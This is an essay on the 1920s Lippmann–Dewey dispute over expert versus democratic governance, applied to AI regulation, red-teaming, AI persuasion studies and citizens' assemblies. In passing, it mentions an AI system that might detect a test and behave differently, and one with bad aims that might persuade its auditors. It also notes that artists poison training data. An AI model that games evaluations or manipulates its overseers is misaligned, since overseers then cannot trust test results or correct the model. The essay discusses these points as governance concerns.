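# The Lippmann–Dewey debate and expert versus democratic governance of AI

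## Dewey's reply, and whether there was a debate

The Lippmann–Dewey debate is the usual name for a disagreement of the 1920s between two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey, over how far ordinary citizens can direct the affairs of a complex society. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann argued that democratic theory assumes an "omnicompetent" citizen, able to judge every public question, and that nobody can be one. People have little time for public affairs and know distant events only through simplified pictures of them. On most questions everyone is therefore an outsider, who has to leave the work to insiders, the people dealing with that question directly. Lippmann wanted the public to step in only occasionally, by backing one group of insiders against another. He also proposed intelligence bureaus, offices of experts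 who would establish facts for officials but not make policy.

In *The public and its problems*, Dewey (1927) first conceded most of this diagnosis. He agreed that belief in an omnicompetent citizen was an illusion, and he thanked Lippmann in a footnote for ideas that run through the whole book, including the parts where the two men disagree. His picture of the American voter is about as bleak as Lippmann's. He wrote that probably not one voter in a thousand read the tariff schedules, that only about half the electorate still voted, and that a conversation about politics soon ended in a yawn. But he rejected the inference that the public's part in government has to be small, which he thought rested on a wrong idea of what a public is and of where knowledge comes from.

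### What makes a public

Dewey starts with acts and their consequences, and turns to institutions later. A conversation between two people is private if its consequences stay between them, but it becomes public business if they are merchants planning to monopolise a market, because the consequences then reach people who had no part in it. He defines a public as everyone affected so seriously by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that someone has to look after those consequences systematically.

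Dewey's example is the blood feud. At first an injury concerned only the man who inflicted it and the man who suffered it. Then friends and relatives joined in on both sides, and quarrels went on for generations. Eventually the families involved recognised where the harm was coming from. This gave them a common interest in stopping it, so they made rules of compensation and appointed people to apply them. Recognition is the step that matters most for the rest of the book, because the people affected can't act as a public until they recognise what is harming them.

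A public in Dewey's sense differs from an electorate because people belong to it when something affects them, however little they know about it. There can be as many publics as there are far-reaching consequences. "Public" also does not mean "beneficial", since, as Dewey points out, states regularly wage war. He thought that no form of state could be right for all times, because technology keeps changing how far an act reaches. A new public typically faces institutions that an older public made for other purposes, and it has to break them to organise.

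Dewey thought industrial society had made recognition nearly impossible. His example was American farmers after the First World War. Wartime demand had pushed up food prices, politicians had urged farmers to grow more, and many had taken on mortgages. When the war ended, impoverished countries stopped buying, costs stayed high, and the farmers were left with the debt. They knew they were in trouble but could not have traced it to its sources, let alone acted on them. Such consequences, he wrote, are "felt rather than perceived". Every railway, factory and loan also affects its own set of people, and these sets overlap. Lippmann had called the public a phantom, but Dewey complained that there were "too many publics", each too scattered for its members to find one another.

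Dewey thought Lippmann had measured the wrong thing by comparing what one person can know with everything that government deals with. Any individual would fall short of that standard. For Dewey, knowledge depends on association, through the language, tools and methods that people inherit and share. A mechanic of the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, as Isaac Newton could not, without being cleverer than Newton. In the same way, Dewey argued, better information in circulation would raise the level at which everybody judges public affairs, with no change in anyone's native ability. Until inquiry replaces secrecy and propaganda, he thought, nobody can tell how well ordinary people would judge. This is a good answer to anyone who treats present ignorance as permanent, but it doesn't show that people would in fact judge well, and Dewey offers little evidence that they would.

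Dewey's remedy has three connected parts. First, social inquiry must be free, which to him meant both that it is uncensored and that investigators study events as they happen, since findings that arrive years late cannot inform a decision. Second, the results must reach people in a form they will want to read. This requires artists as well as researchers, because a newspaper that was merely a daily edition of a sociology journal would have few readers. Third, people who know each other must discuss the results, because Dewey thought print leaves a public only partly formed until people talk about what they have read. He called the goal a Great Community, in contrast to the Great Society, the political theorist Graham Wallas's name for the modern world of remote and impersonal connections.

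The local part of this programme seems inconsistent with the rest. In Dewey's own account, the causes of the farmers' trouble are distant and invisible, and talking with neighbours would not help the farmers see them. His answer is that local discussion depends on inquiry. Investigators trace the causes, and the community works out what they mean for its life. This answer is coherent, but it requires local communities to exist, and Dewey said he could not predict whether they would recover.

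### Experts and the shoe that pinches

Dewey set out the case for technocracy, government in which experts make the decisions, in terms its supporters could have accepted. On this argument, sanitation, housing, transport, city planning and taxation are technical matters, like the design of an engine, which nobody settles by a vote.

Dewey had several replies. One was that if the masses are as ignorant, jealous and unstable as alleged, they are unlikely to submit to rule by intellectuals. The experts would need allies, and would end up either as tools of big business or sharing power with the masses. Another was that technical skill applies after someone has settled what the policy is for. An engineer can say how to build a railway line, but engineering skill doesn't settle whether the town should have one.

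People remember the book for its reply about knowledge. Dewey wrote that the man who wears the shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it ...", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Experts who form a class of their own lose contact with the needs they are supposed to serve, so that the wise "cease to be wise". They are left with private knowledge, which Dewey did not count as knowledge at all in social matters. He therefore claimed that a government of experts whom the masses cannot inform of their needs will be an oligarchy run for the few. His argument applies even to experts who are not corrupt, because isolation is enough to spoil their judgement.

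Dewey therefore wanted experts to investigate and make the facts known, but not to frame or execute policy. In his view, citizens need not be able to carry out the investigations, but they must be able to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns. He valued voting chiefly because it forces people to argue, consult and persuade beforehand, which reveals troubles that officials would otherwise miss.

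The example of the shoe has limits. The wearer feels a pinch at once, in their own foot, but much of Dewey's book is about harms whose victims do not know the cause. Some harms also hurt nobody until it is too late to prevent them, so the people affected have nothing to report beforehand. In a chapter summarised in Bjørkdahl's *Lippmann, Dewey, and Democracy in a Hailstorm*, Patricia Roberts-Miller goes further. She argues that Lippmann and Dewey both overrated direct knowledge, and that research on confirmation bias and in-group favouritism shows that people reason badly from it. Her argument is a good reason not to treat testimony as conclusive, but testimony is still needed, since a shoemaker who never asks the wearer has even less to go on.

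Dewey does not say in the book which institutions would do all this. He declined to recommend changes in political machinery, and called it "somewhat futile" to consider them before the social conditions existed. He saw nothing sacred in universal suffrage, frequent elections or majority rule, which he regarded as devices that had met particular needs. He said he was naming conditions without which a democratic public could not organise, and that he would not try to explain how they might come about. This reticence is consistent with his experimental view of the state, but it leaves a circular problem that he does not say how to solve. A public needs honest inquiry and a better press to find itself, but by his own account the people who profit from a bad press will meet no resistance until a public has found itself.

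### Two favourable reviews and no answer

Before writing his own book, Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's for *The New Republic* and treated them with respect. He called *Public Opinion* "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned" and described *The Phantom Public* as a constructive contribution. Ralston quotes both descriptions in *Deliberative Democracy as a Matter of Public Spirit*. In *Dos reseñas de John Dewey sobre Walter Lippmann*, a Spanish translation of the two reviews, Catalán finds no term or thesis of Lippmann's that Dewey distorts or takes out of context.

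Dewey's 1922 review still raises objections, and the main ones reappear in his 1927 book. In Catalán's translation, Dewey finds the critical part of *Public Opinion* better than the constructive part. Lippmann wanted his intelligence bureaus to serve officials. Dewey thought that organised knowledge should go to the press first, and that Lippmann had given up on newspapers too quickly by assuming they could not change. He suggested that continuous reporting that connected the day's events with their underlying forces might be more sensational, in a good sense, than what the papers printed. He also thought it would be the only sure protection against the paper-shuffling that Lippmann feared from a closed body of experts.

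In the 1925 review, Dewey raised a different doubt, that Lippmann may have been attacking a straw man. He suggested that most of the people who built democratic government wanted only to make rulers answer to voters from time to time, which is close to what Lippmann was proposing. He also asked, if the national public was unfit to judge a question like Prohibition, what would protect the country from rulers who felt just as strongly about it. He did not think the danger of foolish laws was unique to democracy.

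In *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, Schudson (2008) could find no printed reply from Lippmann, and no contemporary who treated Dewey's reviews as a notable confrontation. If a debate requires two people to answer each other, there was none, though Dewey was certainly answering Lippmann, as Schudson says.

Ralston proposes instead that Lippmann's real opponents were American Progressives such as the judge Learned Hand, who trusted majority voting but doubted that voters could deliberate, and that Dewey mediated between them and Lippmann. This reading fits the tone of the reviews, but it fits less well with the end of Dewey's book, where he plainly argues against rule by intellectuals and for something Lippmann thought impossible.

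### How the two men became opponents

The debate in its familiar form dates from the 1980s, and Schudson traces it largely to James Carey, an influential American scholar of media and journalism. Carey first wrote about the two men together in a 1982 essay. He preferred Dewey, whose hopefulness he wanted to recover for the study of communication, but Schudson considers the essay fair to both. Carey's tone changed in a paper he prepared for a Santa Barbara conference in 1986 and published the following year. It claimed that Lippmann thought voters "inherently incompetent to direct public affairs" and saw society's only hope in a "new order of samurai", a class of experts who would mould the public mind whether or not the masses wanted it. Carey repeated the charge in 1995, adding that Lippmann had taken "the public out of politics".

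Others took up the theme. The historian Thomas Bender wrote in 1987 that Lippmann had defended the expert and the insider against the claims of a democratic public. The historian and social critic Christopher Lasch cited Carey with approval in a 1990 essay on the lost art of argument, in which he blamed a more professional press for the decline of political debate. In 1996 the journalist James Fallows wrote that Lippmann wanted trained experts to manage both the country's journalism and its government. The columnist E. J. Dionne took no explicit side, but he quoted the same line from Carey that Lasch had, about the press carrying on "the conversation of our culture".

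Schudson argues against this portrait from Lippmann's texts, and most of his case is strong. Lippmann denied that citizens are omnicompetent, but Schudson could find no passage in which he called voters incompetent. The distinction matters because the limits Lippmann described apply to everybody, since each of us is an outsider on nearly every question. Lippmann wanted experts to supply officials with facts and to stay out of the decision. An expert's power, he wrote, "depends upon separating himself from those who make the decisions". This is hard to reconcile with the image of experts as samurai. Schudson never found that word in Lippmann, and connects it with the novelist H. G. Wells, whom Lippmann admired.

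One of Schudson's objections is mistaken. Bender quoted Lippmann as saying that outsiders are "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant, and often meddlesome", and Schudson objects that these are the words of anti-democratic critics whom Lippmann was reporting in order to reject. Lippmann does report such critics in *The Phantom Public*, and he rejects their belief in an inborn difference between the masterful few and the ignorant many, but the phrase he gives them is "uninformed, irrelevant and meddlesome". The phrase Bender quoted comes a little later, where Lippmann is writing in his own voice about anyone who tries to direct an affair from outside it. Bender quoted him accurately, but his book would still mislead a reader, because "insiders" sounds like a social elite and Lippmann meant a position that changes from one question to the next.

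Schudson also concedes that Lippmann was in one respect more elitist than Carey thought, since Lippmann's experts report to officials, which leaves the general public a step further from the daily work of government.

Schudson offers an explanation, which he admits is partly guesswork, for why so many careful readers got this wrong at about the same time. By Ronald Reagan's second term, the country's turn to the right was clearly going to last, and writers on the left were mourning a lost public life. Marxism was collapsing as a source of criticism, and Carey disliked the postmodern theory offered in its place. Dewey supplied a homegrown American tradition, and a tradition is easier to present when it includes an opponent. Carey's version also appealed to the public journalism movement of the early 1990s, whose members wanted newspapers to foster civic discussion. All this is plausible, but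 Schudson's own reading can be explained by its time in the same way, since he remarks that expertise looked more precious in 2008, under George W. Bush, than it had in 1990. Explaining why people adopted a reading cannot show that it is false, so the case against Carey's version has to rest on the quotations.

Bjørkdahl lists the communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen among the main contributors to the revision. She wrote a 2008 chapter on Lippmann as the "straw man" of communication research and a 2009 article whose title, "Phantom Conflict", summarizes its position on the debate. Bjørkdahl also notes that Lana Rakow has challenged the evidence behind the revision and restated Carey's preference for Dewey.

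The most recent large contribution is Tom Arnold-Forster's *Walter Lippmann: An Intellectual Biography* (2025). A contributor to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog says that Arnold-Forster has read everything Lippmann wrote, and credits him with reminding readers that late twentieth-century scholars created the debate. According to a review in Compact, Arnold-Forster thinks both Lippmann and Dewey wanted public argument to contest experts and ultimately to control them. His evidence includes Lippmann's attack in print on the intelligence tester Lewis Terman in the 1920s, which challenged a scientific authority in front of general readers. On this account, the two men disagreed about Dewey's belief that democracy would ideally produce "a fully expert citizenry".

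The example of Terman is telling, but the last claim does not match *The Public and Its Problems*. Dewey says there that most people do not need the knowledge and skill to conduct investigations, only the ability to judge how the results bear on their common concerns. That ability is at most a very modest kind of expertise.

The older picture persists in reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* introduces the 1927 book as a defence of participatory ideals against sceptics such as Lippmann, which is accurate but incomplete. Even Catalán, who is careful on the question of Dewey's fairness, describes Lippmann's programme as technocratic.

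### Where they really part

The revision establishes that Lippmann and Dewey agreed on an important point: both wanted experts to find facts, and neither wanted them to make policy. It is therefore a mistake to use "Lippmann" as shorthand for technocracy. Bjørkdahl welcomes the effort to tone down the opposition between the two men, but still judges their visions of democracy very different in significant ways, and the texts support him on at least three points.

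Lippmann and Dewey disagree about whether experts can learn what the public needs without the public's help. Lippmann's expert speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves, among them "mute people, unborn people", and for events that no voter sees. Schudson remarks that if this worked, experts would represent the public better than voters do. Dewey thought it could not work, because people discover what they need partly by discussing it, and a survey that leaves out the discussion will get their needs wrong. Lippmann's view is supported by the fact that nobody can consult the unborn, and that the farmers of 1920 could not have named the cause of their ruin. Housing is a case in Dewey's favour, since an office can measure a town's housing accurately and still not learn what its residents would hate to lose.

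Their second difference concerns the role of citizens. Lippmann wanted them to intervene only occasionally, watching for signs that insiders are abusing their position and then supporting one side or the other, after somebody else has decided what the question is. Dewey put the public's work earlier, in the inquiry and argument through which people discover that they share a problem. Lippmann is more convincing on time and attention, which are scarce, and Dewey never explained how busy people would find enough of either. His definition of a public eases the difficulty somewhat, because each public forms around consequences that its members already feel, so nobody has to follow every issue. But a person can belong to dozens of such publics, as Dewey knew. Robert Westbrook, Dewey's biographer, reluctantly concluded that Lippmann "had the better of Dewey". Ralston reports this remark before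 rejecting the idea that there was a contest between the two.

A third dispute, over whether democracy is more than a way of running a government, underlies the other two. Lippmann judged political arrangements by how well they handle problems, and if a smaller public role handled them better, he saw little to regret. Dewey thought the democratic idea has to reach the family, the school, industry and religion as well as the state. He called it "the idea of community life itself", by which he meant that people share, according to their capacity, in directing the groups they belong to. Evidence about the quality of decisions can therefore settle only part of the disagreement. If someone had proved that well-informed officials, checked at elections, made better policy than any public inquiry could, Lippmann would have won his argument, and Dewey would have had to give up his claim that rulers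 cut off from the public cannot stay wise. But Dewey would still have held that people governed this way were missing something they ought to have.

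## Should experts or the public govern AI?

Dewey worried about rulers losing touch with the public, and Lippmann worried that the public had no time to learn. Writers on AI have raised both worries again, sometimes naming Dewey and Lippmann.

### Lippmann and Dewey in writing on AI

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, began from a common safeguard called the human in the loop, a person who watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong. Rahwan thought this works where everyone shares a goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and everyone on board wants to land safely. He thought it was not enough for software that drives millions of cars or picks the news for millions of readers, because people disagree about what such software should do. Somebody has to decide, for instance, how far a car may protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. He wanted society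 as a whole to settle such trade-offs and then check that the software followed those decisions.

Rahwan quotes Lippmann's remark that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle", and sees a lot of merit in it. But he thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's part in shaping moral values, which are the standard for judging experts and algorithms. Dewey, whom Rahwan does not cite, would have agreed, though probably not with Rahwan's methods. These included an online survey in which people had already made over 30 million choices about what driverless cars should do in moral dilemmas, and software that measures reactions on social media. Both record opinions people already hold, whereas Dewey thought people find out what they want partly by discussing it.

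Other researchers have used Lippmann's and Dewey's ideas to interpret public red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make AI models misbehave to expose their failures. They observed the best-known event, at the DEF CON computer security conference in August 2023, and interviewed 28 people who practise or teach red-teaming. They distinguish feedback that improves a system from feedback that helps the public oversee it. The Adversarial Nibbler contest mostly produced the first kind, since participants looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. At an event in Greenwood, Tulsa, in February 2024, participants also explored how the technology might affect Black life, which comes closer to oversight.

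This distinction matters because a company can collect thousands of reports from volunteers and still decide alone what counts as a failure. One practitioner complained that nobody outside the companies knows how a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer affects later training. A student who took part in a red-teaming event suspected that the companies wanted the participants' data more than their opinions. But the interviews also support Lippmann. One organiser said that people don't care how developers build AI and just want protection, and a participant in Tulsa thought the exercise overwhelmed beginners. The researchers describe Lippmann as favouring technocracy, a reading Schudson disputes, but their distinction doesn't depend on it.

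In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). His reason is that companies selling expert-level help lose money and reputation if their products give partisan or false answers. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the word "technocratising" to the essay. According to Hvylya, an online magazine, Williams compares chatbots with Lippmann's intelligence bureaus. He thinks chatbots have an advantage over human experts because they answer each person's own questions patiently and without condescension.

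Chatbots are only partly like Lippmann's bureaus. The bureaus reported to officials, whereas anyone can question a chatbot, which is nearer to Dewey's wish that knowledge should reach the public directly and in a form people want. Lippmann also insisted on separating fact-finding from decision-making, which chatbots do not do. Roper objects that chatbots put knowledge under the control of a few owners with no interest in challenging the powerful. This objection is strongest for questions about AI itself, since a user who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is consulting the product of a company that the regulation would bind.

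Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might make people's views less diverse. A writer in UnHerd, criticising a similar argument by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, doubts that views will converge at all, because models tend to agree with whoever is using them. Both effects could be real, since a chatbot might correct a user's mistake about vaccines and still agree with their political views.

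### The case for experts

Much of the case for experts rests on technical difficulty. Rahwan explained that reading a modern AI system's code reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on data. Someone has to test the system, and Rahwan warned that it might detect the test and behave differently, like a car fitted with a device to cheat on emissions checks. Designing a test that avoids this takes specialists. When two specialists disagree about the result, a voter can judge between them by little except their reputations.

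AI also changes quickly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey study for the AI company Anthropic, raises the possibility that future models will build their own successors, which could speed up progress further. A two-year public inquiry may produce rules for systems that nobody uses any more.

The need for secrecy also limits public discussion of AI. If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, attackers can use it the same day, so security researchers often tell the owner first and allow time for a repair. This means a few people must know about a danger before everyone else and act on it without public discussion. Dewey wanted free inquiry whose results reach everybody, but he did not have to deal with findings that become dangerous on publication.

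The last argument is that public opinion can be manipulated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that access to the most powerful AI, rather than the stronger case or the better advocate, could come to decide political contests. Whoever paid to change public opinion would then also be steering any government that followed it.

Together, these writers' points make a serious argument that a small number of trained people who can keep information secret should make the decisions about AI, though none of the writers proposes to shut the public out.

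### The case for the public

Supporters of a larger public role can accept that AI is difficult and still deny that experts should decide how much risk to take. Rahwan gives the example of a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents, but nobody wants it, so regulators look for a balance that society will accept. An engineer can estimate how many people will die at each speed, but can't determine from that estimate how many deaths are worth accepting for faster travel.

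AI involves choices of the same kind. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to it. Specialists can say how likely each outcome is, but they have no special authority on how many lost jobs a cure would justify. Rahwan's account also weakens the argument from speed, because he wanted the public to give feedback on rules at the pace of legislation, not on every small decision.

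People affected by a system may also notice things that its makers do not. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study based on observation at three public events, found that participants raised kinds of harm that companies' own testers typically miss. This is good evidence for Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches, at least for bias and offensive stereotypes, which users can recognise when they meet them. It is weaker evidence when it comes to dangers that nobody has yet experienced. For example, people do not learn from daily life whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

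Alice Siu, of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, argues that without a public role in writing the rules, people will learn the consequences of technology companies' decisions only when investigative reporting exposes them. Lippmann was content for outsiders to step in late, once insiders had visibly failed. Waiting for such a failure is much less reasonable when society can't undo the damage.

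Who employs the experts also matters. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, points to a contradiction in what AI's leading figures say. To raise money, they stress how completely AI will transform society, but if they are even partly right, it is hard to believe that private companies are the best guides for that transformation. This objection to rule by companies would not count against experts who worked for someone else.

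### What insiders and outsiders expect

Lippmann argued that people respond to a simplified picture of the world, which he called the pseudo-environment, rather than to the world itself. This would be a strong reason to limit the public's role in governing AI if the public simply misunderstood what AI can do. A survey by Sacher and colleagues offers a partial test of whether it does. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

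The staff expected AI to advance faster than the public did. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

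Yet both groups reasoned similarly about jobs. In each, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers attribute the gap in expectations to different experience of AI rather than different theories of how the economy works. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

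The two groups agreed about the present and reasoned alike about jobs, which weakens the view that the public is too confused to take part. But their forecasts differed, and this matters a great deal for policy, because a country that expects 5% growth will prepare differently from one that expects 17%. The staff may know better because they work with AI all day, or their forecasts may differ because people who doubt the technology are less likely to apply to an AI company. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it covers one company. It supports giving the public more of the staff's evidence, as Dewey asked, but does not show that the staff's forecasts are right.

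### Whose opinions can AI change?

The evidence that AI can change opinions is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some chatted with an AI and others with a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

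The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. So the AI did not win through irresistible wording, and someone who changes their mind after reading more relevant facts has not obviously been manipulated. But, as Lippmann would have seen at once, a person in a 14-minute chat has little chance to check those facts.

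These figures measure opinion immediately after a conversation, and effects outside experiments may be smaller. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will be difficult to produce at scale, and that most people will keep consuming little political news. This inattention, which was Lippmann's main complaint about citizens, may protect them from persuasion.

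The argument from manipulation also applies to small groups of experts. In the British experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that an AI system with bad aims might persuade the people who audit it. Officials' knowledge gives them some protection, but someone who wanted to influence AI policy would need to win over perhaps a few dozen of them, compared with millions of voters if the public governed.

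### How independent are the experts?

Mulgan's objection would be much weaker if people from outside the companies did the judging. Rahwan suggested a similar arrangement, in which professional algorithm auditors would test systems against standards set in advance. For example, an auditor might give a hiring program sample job applications to see whether it discriminates on irrelevant grounds. This is close to the role Lippmann had in mind for experts.

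Outsiders can test AI models safely only if the companies allow it. Researchers who studied public red-teaming point out that US law does not protect people who test models in good faith, and that those who test without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. An auditor who needs a company's consent is not fully independent of it, even if the company does not pay them.

Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from an audit. If an auditor finds a weakness that would help attackers, readers cannot examine the details and have to trust the auditor's judgement. Dewey's complaint about experts with private knowledge applies here even if everyone is honest.

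Americans seem to distinguish between kinds of expert too. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's large survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. Over 70% wanted the government to have a role in regulating it. These respondents were not demanding that citizens decide everything, but fewer than half trusted independent experts to decide.

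### When affected people organise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that a constant theme of his essays is "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. No country has held such a vote, so the second claim is a guess. But some people affected by AI have organised without a vote.

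The red-teaming researchers give artists as an example. Many artists regard AI-generated art as theft, because developers trained commercial models on their work without consent or payment. They have responded with public call-outs, lawsuits and bans or warning labels on art-sharing sites. Some have also used data poisoning, altering images so that a model trained on them learns badly.

The researchers present these protests as a form of public deliberation. The artists also fit Dewey's definition of a public well, because other people's dealings had affected them and they had identified the cause and organised to control it. They could object to how the makers of image generators had obtained the pictures without understanding how the generators work.

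The same protests show that a public forms more easily around some consequences than others. An artist can recognise their own style in a generated picture, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to organise. Artists also bear much of the harm from AI art while other people enjoy cheap pictures, so a rule that is right for artists may be wrong for society as a whole. Dewey could have replied that anyone who would be seriously harmed by such a rule also belongs to a public. But those people are scattered, and each has less reason to organise than an artist whose living is at stake.

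### The Statement on Superintelligence

One prominent proposal would give both experts and the public a veto. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

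The two conditions divide the work roughly as Lippmann and Dewey might have agreed to. Scientists judge whether the technology is safe, and the public judges whether it wants it. The arrangement favours caution because the ban stays in place unless both groups approve lifting it. That is defensible for a technology that might do irreversible harm, but some of the harm from delay would fall on people who are waiting for a cure.

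The statement leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met. Many of the scientists who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build it, so a consensus that included them would differ from one that excluded them. Public buy-in is even harder to establish. An opinion poll would be quick, but it would mostly collect the views of people who had never had a reason to study the question. A referendum would give them a reason to study it, but both sides could campaign using the persuasive AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

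## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge a proposal. Referendums depend on millions of voters studying a question that most of them have no time for. Supporters of citizens' assemblies propose consulting far fewer people and giving them much more time.

### How an assembly works

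*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary assembly on how the UK should deal with the risks of AI persuasion. Organisers choose 100 people by lottery (sortition) so that the group roughly matches the population in age, gender, region, education and home ownership. Members meet for 60 hours over six full days and four evenings. They hear from AI developers, policy specialists and groups with a stake in the outcome, then discuss the evidence in small groups and full sessions run by independent facilitators. Officials and experts comment on the draft recommendations. The members then settle the final list, and the government replies in public.

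Citizens' assemblies directly answer Lippmann's point about time. Nobody has to be an omnicompetent citizen, because each member studies one question and serves only for a limited time. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, accepts that not everyone can take part in every decision, and values choosing members by lottery because it rotates the responsibility. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls the lottery "a kind of time-saving measure", arguing that 1,000 people tend to reach the same conclusion as 10,000 or 100,000.

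Tang's claim is roughly right about the opinions people bring with them. If half a population holds some view, 19 out of 20 random samples of 1,000 people will contain between 47% and 53% who hold it. For a sample of 40, the range is about 35% to 65%. But sampling theory cannot show that two groups would agree after weeks of discussion, because each would hear its own experts and be swayed by its own members. The samples are also not fully random. Organisers can match the population's age and education, but they can only choose from people willing to give up several weekends to talk about policy.

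People who are not chosen learn nothing from the lottery itself. They remain outsiders on the question and have to trust the assembly members instead of the officials. Tang accepts that they need other ways to take part.

### What governments and companies have tried

In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how its government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent three weekends on subjects from bias to the environmental impact of data centres, put in over 1,000 hours in total, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. New America does not report any decision by the county to adopt those 35.

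Taiwan went further in 2024, when fraudsters were using deepfakes of famous people to advertise bogus investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, and from those who volunteered it chose 447 people to mirror the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang says the one rule was that each group had to find something all its members could live with, so the most drastic ideas went no further. The assembly backed labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses, and slowing down services that refused to comply. More than 85% of members were happy with the package, and the rest said they could live with it. By Tang's account, the measures became law two months later, and official figures showed deepfake investment scams down by more than 94% in 2025.

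This is the best evidence that people in power will act on an AI assembly's advice. But it comes from the minister whose project it was, and few people openly defend fake investment advertising. An assembly on how many jobs companies may automate would divide people whose interests conflict. The fall in scams also followed a law that officials might have written equally well without an assembly.

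The final votes in Snohomish County and Taiwan show agreement, but not how much members learned or changed their minds. To measure that, organisers would have to ask members the same questions before and after the assembly, and also ask a comparison group that did not take part.

AI companies have run larger exercises that achieved less. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews their record in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026. In 2022 Meta, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Its two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants. OpenAI's 2023 programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme,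 says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

Anthropic's exercise had the clearest effect on a product. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the results, and in some areas it was less biased than the model trained on the company's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution that the company published for its models in January 2026. Landemore takes this as proof that the company has a method for consulting the public but is unwilling to use it.

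### Who has to act on the results?

Ordinary government consultations on AI have a discouraging record. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three calls for comment that anyone could answer. The United States received 326 comments, Colombia 73 and Australia 510. Colombia gave people about a week to respond, and six days after the deadline it published a final plan that kept the draft's structure and content intact. The Colombian ministry told the researchers that it had analysed and used the comments, but the plan did not show where. American officials said they had listened but did not explain what had changed.

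Australia did more. It held town halls and roundtables, published a summary of what people said, and set up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards in response. The most visible result of consulting the public was therefore a larger role for experts. Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the three governments truly responsive.

A lottery would have helped with one of these problems, since more than half of Colombia's replies came from academics. It would not have made officials read the replies. Ovadya and colleagues address this with a scale of how much power an organisation has handed over:

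- At level 0 the organisation decides alone.
- At level 1 it hears recommendations and does what it likes with them.
- At level 2 citizens write the actual rules, which take effect unless the organisation rejects them by a procedure it fixed in advance.
- At level 3 it has no veto, provided the rules are feasible.
- At level 4 it also commits itself to calling a binding process whenever some condition is met, such as the release of a new model.
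- At level 5 citizens control when and how such processes happen.

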